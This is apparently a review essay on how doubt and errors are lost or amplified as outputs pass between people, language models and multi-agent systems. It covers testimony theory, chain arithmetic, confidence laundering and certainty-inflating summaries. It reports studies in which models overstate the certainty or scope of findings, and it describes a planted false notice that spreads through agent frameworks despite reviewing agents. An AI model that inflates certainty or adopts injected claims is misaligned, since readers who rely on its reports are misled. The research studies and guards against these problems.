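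Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or checked all of it. If knowing a result required having the evidence for it, perhaps no individual would know that what the paper reported was true. Hardwig thinks people can have good reasons for a belief without having the evidence themselves, as long as they have good reasons to think that someone else has it. He also thinks deferring to an expert is often more rational than working things out alone.

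But Hardwig's argument concerns people who depend on someone with good evidence. Christianson cites Hardwig's principle that if A knows that B knows something, then A knows it too, and accepts that knowledge can be shared in this way. Beliefs that rest on trust are weaker, because Bob may hold one on assumptions that Alice rejects or has never heard of. Knowing that he holds it therefore doesn't give her the right to hold it. If the analyst knew that 9.25% of the letters report an injury, that would settle the matter for the committee, but the analyst's acceptance of the figure settles very little.

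Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, requires less of hearers. He holds that people are entitled to accept what they are told without first gathering evidence that the speaker is reliable, provided that they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. He argues that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth. He compares this to memory in a long proof, where someone at line 40 may rely on line 3 without proving it again.

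On this view the committee may be entitled to believe the 9.25% figure until it has a reason for doubt. But Burge distinguishes the hearer's entitlement to believe a claim from the hearer's knowledge, which also depends on what supports the claim further back in the chain. The committee can be blameless in believing the figure even if it is wrong, so being entitled to believe it doesn't make it safe to build on.

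In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) denies that hearers have a general right to believe what they are told. A hearer must assess whether this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject on this occasion. The assessment can be quick and largely unconscious, as when someone notices a salesman's evasive answer. Most committees could assess a colleague this way. However, the colleague may be sincere and good at writing reports, and the committee would then find nothing wrong even if the model were terrible. Fricker's demand protects the committee against an unreliable source in the chain only if someone able to judge that source assesses it and the committee learns the result.

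Lackey challenges the idea that people in a chain of testimony can pass on only knowledge they have themselves. *Testimonial Knowledge and Transmission* (1999) describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils come to know that the theory is true, although she doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey adds the case of a woman who consistently misperceives the animals she sees and consistently lies about them. Her misperceptions and lies cancel out, so her reports are reliably true even though she doesn't believe them.

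If Lackey is right, the reliability of the statements matters more than the beliefs of the people who make them. An analyst who thinks the model is useless can still pass on its flags without making them less reliable, as long as the flags are copied accurately. The more common danger is that people believe a wrong figure and pass it on. Everyone who handled the 9.25% may have been sincere, careful and convinced, but that did not correct the error in the figure when it was first calculated from the model's flags.

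### Testimony or instrument reading

All of these accounts are about human speakers. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's output counts as testimony or as an instrument reading, like a thermometer's.

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge extends his view to machines, arguing that a person can be entitled to accept a computer's mathematical result in much the same way as another person's word. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) proposes a middle position called quasi-testimony, in which a machine's statements can function like testimony under some conditions but differ from it in important ways. For instance, machines make different kinds of mistakes from people and lack a human speaker's moral standing.

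In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They include the second requirement because assertion is a social practice with norms. They think a language model trained further to give correct answers may meet the first requirement but fails the second. They also allow that a person can use an AI system to make an assertion by proxy, in which case the assertion is the person's own.

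The duties of an analyst who passes on an output depend on whether it is testimony or a reading. If it is testimony, the analyst can act as a messenger and report, for example, "The model says that this letter reports an injury." Anyone with doubts can then question the model as the speaker. If the output is a reading, there is no speaker to question, and the analyst is the first person in the chain to vouch for anything. The analyst should then give the recipient the information a careful user of any instrument would, including which model produced the reading, from what input, and how often such readings are wrong.

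The view of a language model as an instrument has a weakness. A thermometer measures one thing on one scale, so testing it at a few temperatures gives good evidence of its accuracy at others. A language model answers all kinds of questions, and its error rate varies from one kind to the next, so testing it on a few kinds gives weaker evidence about the rest. When the model explains one of its answers, the explanation is another output that needs its own evidence, even though it feels natural to treat the model as a speaker who can explain itself.

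The instrument view still seems the safer default for handoffs. If people treat a model as a speaker when nobody vouches for its output, each of them can act as a messenger, and no one is responsible for the claim. Wrongly treating the model as an instrument does less harm, because at worst someone supplies an error rate that the recipient didn't strictly need.

### The arithmetic of chains

So far, each person in the chain has passed on the same claim, but often each step adds something new. Suppose the case for a larger safety budget depends on five steps: a count of injuries, a comparison with last year, a judgement about which product is to blame, a forecast, and an estimate of what prevention would cost. Suppose also that each step is right 95% of the time, and that the conclusion counts as sound if all five are right.

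If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Otherwise, it is between 75% and 95%, depending on how much the errors overlap. In 100 such conclusions, each step goes wrong in five. If all the steps go wrong in the same five conclusions, the other 95 are sound. If no two steps go wrong in the same conclusion, 25 conclusions are wrong and 75 are sound.

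In general, the chance of a sound conclusion is at most the reliability of the least reliable step, and at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' error rates (or zero, if that is negative).

| Steps, each right 95% of the time | Sound if errors are independent | Range whatever the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% to 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% to 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% to 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% to 95% |

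According to the Columbia slide, a chain of trust is as secure as its weakest link. For ordinary errors this is too optimistic, because the weakest link sets only an upper limit on the chain's reliability. The lower limit is useful for planning. For example, if each step is right 99% of the time, a five-step conclusion will be sound at least 95% of the time, however the errors are related.

The 77% figure also holds without independence if each step is right 95% of the time when everything before it was right. Multiplying the five rates then gives the exact answer. People get these rates by testing each step on correct inputs. If they instead test each step on whatever the previous step produces, they get a different rate, and only the range is certain.

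This calculation can make a chain look worse than it is. If a reviewer at the end corrects 60% of the unsound conclusions, the share of sound ones rises from 77% to 91%. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 5% of the sound conclusions, the share is 87%. A reviewer who corrected 90% of the unsound conclusions and introduced no errors would raise it to almost 98%. This is above the supposed upper limit because a conclusion would no longer need every step to be right the first time. Whether later steps in real systems catch errors or amplify them has to be measured.

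A conclusion can also be true even though a step went wrong. If five people in turn copy a yes-or-no answer, and each independently flips it 5% of the time, a second flip undoes the first. The final answer matches the original 80% of the time, although all five people copy it correctly only 77% of the time.

The calculation can also overestimate the chain's reliability, usually because the 95% came from tests on other cases, as the seller's figures for the letter model did. Multiplying five such figures gives a precise result even though nobody has tested the chain itself.

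### Reports with one origin

Chains can also branch and meet again. Suppose the 9.25% appears in the colleague's report, a sales department presentation and a trade magazine. A committee member who sees all three may feel much surer of the figure than someone who saw only the report. If the sales department and the magazine both copied the report, that extra confidence has no basis.

Treating copies of a report as independent evidence makes a claim seem more certain than it is. Suppose a claim starts with even odds of being true, and a report appears that is nine times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This raises the odds to 9 to 1, so the claim is now 90% likely to be true. Two other reports then copy the first. Someone who sees only the copies and takes them to be independent multiplies the odds by nine twice and gets 81 to 1, or almost 99%, which implies a one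 in 82 chance of error. Someone who counts the original as well gets 729 to 1, or 99.9%. The correct figure is still 90%, with a one in ten chance of error, because the copies would repeat the first report whether the claim was true or false.

Jøsang and colleagues illustrate this with friends who all predict sunshine because they saw the same weather forecast. In a larger example, which they call "mass hysteria", person A passes an opinion of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to six others, who also pass it to one another without knowing where it came from. Everybody trusts everybody else to the same degree. The last person in the group, G, should count only A's opinion, which is (0.49, 0.07, 0.44) after discounting. But if G treats every route by which the opinion arrived as independent, the result is (0.76, 0.11, 0.13). G is then more certain than A, the only person with any evidence. G's opinion corresponds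 to about twelve favourable observations, although A had only seven.

Discounting at every link doesn't prevent this. G discounted each report properly, and each long route counted for very little, but there were enough of them to outweigh the discounts.

Jøsang and colleagues offer a different way to combine opinions that share evidence. They add up the observations behind independent opinions and average fully dependent ones. Averaging two copies of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), while adding their observations would give roughly (0.84, 0.11, 0.05). They average the shared part and add the rest when opinions partly overlap and the size of the overlap is known.

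All this requires someone to know what the opinions have in common. Jøsang therefore wants people to base referrals only on first-hand experience, or to remove what they heard from others before giving one. When Bob tells Alice what he heard from Claire about a mechanic, it is better for him to pass on Claire's recommendation unaltered than to give a new opinion based on it. Then, if Alice also hears from Claire directly, she can see that it is the same recommendation.

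People who pass on AI outputs often put the answer in their own words, which Jøsang advises against. Rewording removes the signs that two reports came from one model. Christianson points out that it can be hard to tell online whether two parties are the same, and AI products make this harder because two assistants with different names may run on the same model. Even different models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

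## How doubt is lost when an output is handed over

The discounting rule in subjective logic assumes that each person in a chain passes on both an opinion and its uncertainty. But often the next person gets only the conclusion, as with the analyst's column of "yes" and "no".

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that AI agents routinely lose doubt like this because of how their parts connect. Agents work through a task in steps and use tools such as web search. Each step has to give the next one something definite, such as a query, a completed form or an answer. The paper uses the term "confidence laundering" for turning an uncertain intermediate result into one that looks reliable and that later steps trust too much.

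### Two states of belief, one query

In their main example, an agent must choose one of three search queries. The table shows the probability it gives each query in two cases.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 |
| Near tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 |

The search engine accepts only one query, so the agent sends the most probable one, which is the same in both cases. Different states of belief can therefore produce the same output. Shi and colleagues measure the spread of belief by its entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.23 for the clear preference and 1.096 for the near tie, close to the maximum of 1.099 for three options. After the handoff, it is zero in both cases because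 only one query is left.

The next step can still try to estimate how risky the query is, but any estimate based on the query alone must be the same in both cases, because the query is the same. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish propagating uncertainty, where some record of the earlier doubt reaches the next step, from re-estimating it, where the next step works out a new figure from what it received.

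Discarding the probabilities can also bias a total. Suppose the model gave each of 40 complaint letters a well-calibrated 60% chance of reporting an injury. About 24 of the letters would report one, but a yes-or-no column would mark all 40 as yes. The analyst could add up the probabilities to get 24, but the colleague who has only the column can't.

The form of an output can add to the problem, because people and programs may take a complete tool call or a correctly formatted field as a sign that somebody has settled its content. In one of Shi and colleagues' illustrations, an agent has to find out where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent passes on a clear two-sentence note that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, and the next step gets no sign that the question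 was still ambiguous.

How much the loss matters depends on how useful the doubt would have been to the next step. If the model's choices in near ties turn out no worse than its clear preferences, the next step loses nothing by not knowing which were near ties. The same is true if all three queries would have found the same page. We need a test to find out whether the lost information was useful, because the many-to-one argument shows only that it was lost.

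### A test with four kinds of handoff

Shi and colleagues ran such a test with HotpotQA, a collection of questions that usually require facts from more than one source. They withheld the collection's supporting passages and made the model, Qwen-1.5B, search the web instead. It wrote a query, read the titles and snippets that a search service returned, and then answered the question.

The model answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. They labelled a question low-uncertainty if nearly all its answers meant the same thing and high-uncertainty if the answers varied widely in meaning.

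A second component then had to work out which label applied. It received the answer either alone or with one of three additions: an uncertainty score, a verbal note about the uncertainty, or information from the model's hidden states (the numbers a model computes internally to produce its output). The area under the ROC curve here measures how well the component ranks high-uncertainty cases above low-uncertainty ones, and guessing again scores 0.5.

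| What the second component received | Area under the ROC curve | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and verbal note | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden-state information | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone contained a little information about the model's uncertainty, and each richer handoff contained more. The question's official difficulty would not have been a substitute, because the researchers classed 78% of easy questions, 82% of medium ones and 77% of hard ones as highly uncertain for this model, with 200 questions at each level.

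Those percentages also make the accuracy column look less impressive. If the questions in the handoff test were split similarly, a component that always answered "high uncertainty" would be right about 79% of the time, and only the hidden-state handoff clearly beats that. The area under the ROC curve is the better column to use, because a component can't score well on it by always giving the same answer.

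The score's poor result is weak evidence about scores in general, because the researchers made the labels by applying a threshold to a single number, the entropy of the 20 answers. A handoff that included this number would have recovered the labels almost perfectly. But computing it takes 20 runs per question, while hidden states are available from one. The test is therefore better evidence that hidden states take less computation to obtain than that they contain more information.

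The labels measure how unstable the answers are, not how often they are wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. The test also covers only one small model, which the researchers chose because its answers are stable on some questions and unstable on others. They expect a stronger model's answers to be stable on many more questions. Detecting doubt is also different from making good use of it. Shi and colleagues present a chart in which several models are less overconfident when they receive an uncertainty signal, but don't explain how they measured this.

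### When the number survives and its meaning changes

A handoff can also preserve a confidence score and still mislead, if the next user takes the score to be about something else. Xia and colleagues, who pointed out that a signal can suit one job and fail at another, describe an uncertainty signal by five things:

- the signal itself, such as a probability, a measure of disagreement or a warning
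- its object, meaning what the uncertainty is about
- its role in a decision, such as ranking cases, stopping a program or informing a person
- the place where it becomes available, such as inside the model, in the system's records, on a screen or in an audit report
- whose uncertainty it expresses, and who uses it

Their example is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether they can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor as an exception under the travel budget policy. The assistant finds passages that cover employees' spending limits but include little about contractors. Doubt about the answer then passes through four stages.

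| Where | Signal | What it is about | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Confidence in the draft | The draft answer | Controlling how the model writes |
| In the system | Score for the draft | The draft answer | Deciding whether to send it on for review |
| On the employee's screen | Warning that the policy passages seem incomplete | Whether there is enough information to decide | Informing the employee |
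| In a governance record | Note that contractor questions often need review | Whether the assistant's working conditions are adequate | Supporting oversight |

At the third stage the object changes from the answer to the information behind it. This does no harm here because the signal also changes, and the employee learns from a warning what is missing. But Xia and colleagues note that the object can change while the signal stays the same.

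Suppose the assistant showed the employee the draft's score, say 0.9, instead of the warning. The score might be a well-calibrated estimate of how likely the draft is to match the passages the assistant found. The employee would probably read it as a 90% chance that company policy allows the purchase, even though the passages hardly mention contractors. The employee could make this mistake without anyone having changed or miscopied the number.

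Xia and colleagues call this object drift. They distinguish it from semantic drift, where converting a signal into another form changes its meaning, and from role mismatch, where someone uses a signal for a stronger purpose than it supports.

Object drift could easily occur with the complaint letters. If the model is on average 80% confident in its flags, the colleague might print "confidence: 80%" beside the 9.25% in the report. The 80% describes flags on individual letters and doesn't show how far the total is from the truth, but readers would think it referred to the 9.25%. Labelling what the 80% refers to might prevent this misunderstanding, but better calibration wouldn't.

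### Qualifications lost in summaries

Writers express much of their doubt through qualifiers such as "may", "in this sample" and "over 26 weeks". A summary has to leave something out, and these are easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without them.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles being summarised. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it made a claim about a whole category without saying how many or which members it applied to, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

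In one study, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary is shorter and easier to read, but a doctor who used it would be relying on a claim that the study's conclusion didn't make.

Summaries had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the original abstracts. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The models differed widely. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary of each, 19 of Claude 2's summaries had one, as did 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Across all the abstracts, none of the Claude models produced summaries that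 differed significantly from the originals in how often they generalised.

Human experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But those experts write for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more often.

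Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard. They counted changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as generalising, though many readers wouldn't notice the difference. They judged only whether claims went beyond the original, not whether the evidence justified the broader claims. This is a reasonable test for a handoff, because someone who receives a summary usually wants to know what the original claimed.

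### Stated certainty in newer models

The models in that study date from March 2025 or earlier. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *From 'May' to 'Is'* and looked at certainty rather than scope. They asked models to paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news, and to paraphrase or simplify sentences from radiology reports. They then used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether the original or the new version sounded more certain.

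The table gives their results for the largest model they tested from each of three companies.

| | News rewrites: certainty changed | News rewrites: certainty raised | Radiology paraphrases: certainty changed | Radiology paraphrases: certainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

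In the radiology sentences, most of the changes made the text sound more certain. In the news rewrites, GPT-5.4 was an exception, lowering certainty about twice as often as it raised it. The conventions of news writing might explain some of the changes, but when Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to news versions written by people, it found changes in only 23.9% of them. They caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison.

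The percentages are approximate, because people don't agree closely about how certain a sentence sounds. In a check with 129 people, the judge model matched the consensus better than the average person did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), but neither figure is high. The rates were lower for whole documents. When five mostly smaller models rewrote or summarised full texts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts and only 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports. Belem and colleagues have not validated the document method against human judgements as thoroughly.

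After one paraphrase, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences, and after it had paraphrased its own output four more times, that rose to 40%. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase, so a long chain of paraphrases isn't always much worse than a short one.

Users can't reliably prevent this with instructions. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Belem and colleagues had more success telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases roughly into balance.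 That would help someone who averages many summaries, but a reader of one summary still wouldn't know whether its certainty had changed.

The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found much less overgeneralisation at zero, the least random setting, and recommend it. Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty at zero. The studies measured different things in different models, so neither result is a good reason to rely on the setting.

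Doubt can also disappear before a model writes anything. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A faithful summary of an abstract can therefore sound more certain than the paper. Abstracts may also be expressing less doubt than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. AI-assisted writing may be the cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

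Sometimes the shortened text goes to another model. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos that one model shortened before another checked them for medical misinformation. Shortening tended to remove conversational hedges, though how much depended on how the researchers designed the input, and formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. A speaker's hesitation may be relevant to whether a claim is misleading, but the checking model may never receive it.

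### Ways to pass doubt on

Several methods can pass on doubt along with an output, and they differ in which information about the doubt they keep, what resources they use, and what access to the model they need.

| Method | What it can preserve | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | How much doubt there is | Leaves out the reason | A stated number, the model's probabilities, or repeated runs |
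| Verbal hedge | Roughly how much doubt, and often why | People read it differently, and rewriting can remove it | Text only |
| Structured fields | Which item is in doubt, the alternatives, and why | Both sides must agree on a format | Control over the format of the handoff |
| Hidden-state carrier | Doubt that the model doesn't put into words | People can't read it | The internals of the sending model, and often of the receiving one |
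| Whole-run calculation | How uncertainty builds up over many steps | Someone must measure and record it at every step | The record of the run, with an uncertainty measure for each step |

A score is easy to produce and easy for programs to use, but it doesn't identify the cause of the doubt, and the right response depends on that cause. If the user's request was ambiguous, the system should ask a question. If the search found too little, it should search again. If two sources conflict, it should check them. A score of 0.6 could arise in any of these cases.

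A sentence can give the reason for doubt, but readers may interpret the strength of that doubt differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asked people to rate the confidence of hedged sentences from 0 to 100. For "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", five ratings ranged from 45 to 65. That spread may be acceptable for someone deciding whether to look up a date, but it would be a problem for a program that accepts anything above 50.

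Structured fields attach the doubt to a particular part of the output. In the complaint letters, each row could hold the flag, a probability, the question it applies to, and a short reason such as "unclear whether the customer or a pet was hurt". In a tool call, the fields could list the possible values of an ambiguous argument, so that the system can ask which one the user meant. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for conversations, in which an assistant marks each assumption as tentative, confirmed, unresolved or invalidated. But someone has to decide in advance which kinds of doubt get a field, and a later step may drop fields it doesn't use.

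Shi and colleagues favour hidden-state carriers for cases where doubt is hard to express in numbers or words. The simplest of the three versions they describe uses a small predictor to turn the hidden states into a score, which is easy to use but has the limitations of any score. Another converts the hidden states into a few vectors that the next model receives as part of its input. The most ambitious passes some of the internal state directly to the next model. The last two require models that can work with each other's internal representations, which rules out many systems that combine different companies' models. They also don't work when the output goes to a person, who can't read vectors or internal states.

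Other methods calculate uncertainty over a whole run. Shi and colleagues class SAUP (2024) with methods that combine the uncertainty of individual steps into one figure for the run, and UProp (2025) with those that model how uncertainty passes from step to step and accumulates. These methods can detect dangers that a score for the final step would miss, such as a confident answer that rests on a doubtful query. Shi and colleagues object that measuring uncertainty along a run doesn't deliver it to the step that needs it. That is a fair objection to a figure calculated after the run. It largely disappears if the system calculates the figure as it goes and gives it to each new step, although the figure would still have the weaknesses of any score.

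Xia and colleagues see a general trade-off in which richer signals keep more distinctions but are harder to pass between components without loss. For handoffs that end with a person, structured fields containing a probability and a brief reason are probably the best compromise. They show how much doubt there is and why, but not where the output came from, which is a separate matter.

### Judging the output at the next step

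Someone who can check an output for themselves may not need to know how unsure the sender was. If a search query returns results that answer the question, it no longer matters that the agent nearly chose a different query. A programmer who receives a piece of code can run it. The receiver may also be a better judge than the sender, especially if the sender is badly calibrated.

Shi and colleagues accept that re-estimation is useful and often necessary. Their test made it harder than it would be in practice, because the component given only the answer had no other information. A real receiver could often see the question and the search results, or run a new search. The 0.618 figure therefore shows how little a receiver can learn from the answer alone, but not how well a capable receiver could do with more information.

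The argument that identical queries must get identical estimates has the same limit. It applies only to estimates based on the query alone, and new evidence can distinguish cases that looked the same at the handoff. So the objection is strongest when the receiver can easily get new evidence, as with code that comes with good tests, and weakest when the receiver has less evidence than the sender had. The committee has the percentage but not the letters, so it cannot reconstruct the model's uncertainty.

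Even a receiver who can check outputs has to decide which ones to check. Suppose a clerk has time to reread 40 of the 185 flagged letters. If the model's probabilities are informative and are passed on, the clerk can use them to choose the 40 most doubtful letters, where the clerk's own judgement is most useful. Without them, the clerk has to choose at random or read all 185 to find out which are unclear.

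Timing also matters, because a receiver may discover a problem only after building on the output. Lin and colleagues gave two Gemini 2.5 models writing, planning and coding tasks in which one message was ambiguous and another clarified it. The conversations contained equivalent information in both orders, but Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of the tasks when the clarification came first and in 42.8% when the ambiguous request did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Lin and colleagues think the models settled on an interpretation early and then patched their work instead of starting again, though they treat the order effect as only a first sign of this.

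Leftovers from the abandoned interpretation were most common in code, where an early assumption can affect the structure of the whole program. Coding tasks scored 0.256 on the measure of these leftovers, and writing tasks scored 0.125. If the same thing happens at handoffs, a warning delivered with the output is more useful than the same doubt discovered three steps later.

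## How errors spread or die out among AI agents

When an AI agent receives an output, it becomes part of the agent's context, the text a language model works from. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles read and build on each other's messages. The company could process its complaint letters this way, with one agent to flag injuries, another to add up the flags, a third to write the report and a fourth to review it. People build such systems partly because they hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes. But an agent may accept a mistake, or introduce one into work that was right.

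### Adoption, correction and override

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe three things that can happen when one agent passes an answer to another. The receiver may adopt the sender's wrong answer, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Whether a handoff between agents reduces errors depends on how often the receiver corrects the sender's wrong answers and how often it replaces right answers with wrong ones. Suppose the sender is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the receiver corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and replaces a share *o* of the right ones with wrong ones. The receiver is then wrong in a share *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o* of cases.

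The model was wrong about 105 of the 2,000 complaint letters. A second agent might recheck every decision, correcting half of the wrong ones and overriding 5% of the right ones. It would correct 52 errors but spoil 95 of the 1,895 right decisions, raising the number of errors to 148. If the first model had been wrong about 400 letters, the same agent would have reduced the errors to 280. The second agent reduces errors if the first model's error rate is above *o*/(*o* + *c*) and adds errors if it is below, where *o* is the share of right decisions it overrides and *c* is the share of wrong decisions it corrects. Here the break-even rate is 9.1%. Overriding right decisions therefore matters more as the first model becomes more accurate.

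Ganguly and colleagues built a method that allows for all three outcomes. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, lets a receiver's criticism of a message weaken the risk it inherits, but a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's estimated risk. The new method estimates the log-odds that the receiver is wrong (the logarithm of the odds) as

*b* + (1 − *r*)*u* + *rw*

Here *b* reflects the receiver's own signs of uncertainty, and *r* is the estimated chance that the sender is wrong. A trained network takes the two agents' messages as input and outputs *u*, the effect of the exchange if the sender was right, and *w*, its effect if the sender was wrong. A positive *w* indicates adoption, a negative *w* indicates correction, and a positive *u* indicates override. In a longer chain, the risk calculated for one agent becomes *r* for the next.

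Suppose the receiver's own signs suggest a 20% chance of error, the sender has a 30% chance of being wrong, *u* is −1 and *w* is 2. The formula gives an 18% chance that the receiver is wrong, but this is only an approximation because the formula averages log-odds instead of probabilities. Calculated separately, the chance is 8% if the sender was right and 65% if it was wrong, for a weighted average of 25%. The gap between the two estimates tends to be largest when the sender's correctness matters a lot and is very uncertain, which is when a user would most want a good estimate.

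The experiments used four-agent systems running on small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters). In 46 of 54 comparisons on mathematics and medical questions, the method distinguished wrong final answers from right ones better than a method that used only the receiver's text. In chains of agents, adding the risk accumulated from earlier agents modestly raised the average area under the ROC curve, from 0.631 to 0.655.

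The most direct evidence about overrides comes from medical questions that the sender answered correctly. Some receivers still got the answer wrong, so a correct answer from one agent doesn't guarantee a correct answer from the next. The method distinguished these receivers from the successful ones with an area under the curve of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.88 for the three model sizes, but these scores don't measure how common overrides are. The method also needs the receiver's finished output, so it can help someone decide which runs to repeat but can't prevent a bad handoff.

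### A model of spread and its threshold

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model how one false claim spreads across many agents and rounds, much as epidemiologists model an infection. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it as a premise, but not if the output mentions the claim only to reject it.

The model has two rates. The transmission rate β is the chance that a message from an adopter leads a reader to adopt the claim in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim, for example after checking it. If *s*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim, its value in the next round is

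(1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

where the product Π covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term represents adopters that keep the claim, and the second represents new adopters. With β at 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of adopting the claim. If it reads two, the chance is 1 − 0.63², or 60%, because the model treats each message as an independent attempt.

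While few agents have adopted the claim, the model predicts that their number will grow if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the communication graph, which shows which agents read which others. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, and it measures how fast the number of routes through the graph multiplies as the routes get longer.

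In a mesh of five agents that all read each other, a route can continue from any agent to four others, so ρ is 4. In a star, four workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, so the number of routes quadruples every two steps. That averages to a factor of 2 per step, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain of five agents, every route ends after at most four steps, so ρ is 0.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to 20 runs of each arrangement. The agents passed on a random codeword, and an agent counted as an adopter if it repeated the codeword exactly.

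| Arrangement of five agents | ρ | β | δ | βρ | Agents with the codeword after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

In the mesh, the fitted rates imply that one adopter becomes about 2.5 after one round, which is the rapid early growth the criterion is meant to detect.

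The chain shows that the criterion can't be relied on as a safety test. Its βρ of zero is below its recovery rate, so the criterion predicts no growth, yet 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword. This is possible because the criterion concerns growth that can sustain itself. In a mesh or a star, a claim can return to an earlier agent and spread again, but in a one-way chain it only moves forward, and after it reaches the end the number of adopters can only fall.

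That fall may come too late to matter. At a recovery rate of 0.5% per round, the number of adopters would take about 139 rounds to halve, but these runs lasted only five. In that time, the claim can pass from the first agent to all the others. Even if each agent had only one chance to pick it up, a transmission rate of 92% would give an expected coverage of 85%. Many practical workflows are chains that run once, and for these, calculating the reliability of each handoff is more informative than the threshold. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

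The fitted rate β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across the three arrangements, but it should be similar in all of them if it measured only how easily an agent accepts a message. Part of the difference may come from the assumption that each message is an independent attempt to persuade. Four agents repeating the same codeword may be little more persuasive than one, and the model can fit this only with a lower β. In that case, a rate measured in a chain would not reliably predict how errors spread in a mesh.

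The fit also used the first-round average as every agent's starting probability. In the chain, this hides where the codeword began, so the close fit is weak evidence that the model can predict spread from a single agent. Agents also had no reason to object to a meaningless codeword, which may explain why the recovery rates are so close to zero.

### A planted error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful error in systems of three or four agents built with six common software frameworks. They put the error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work.

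In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, adoption averaged 89.2%. The configurations included reviewing agents, but these didn't reliably stop the spread.

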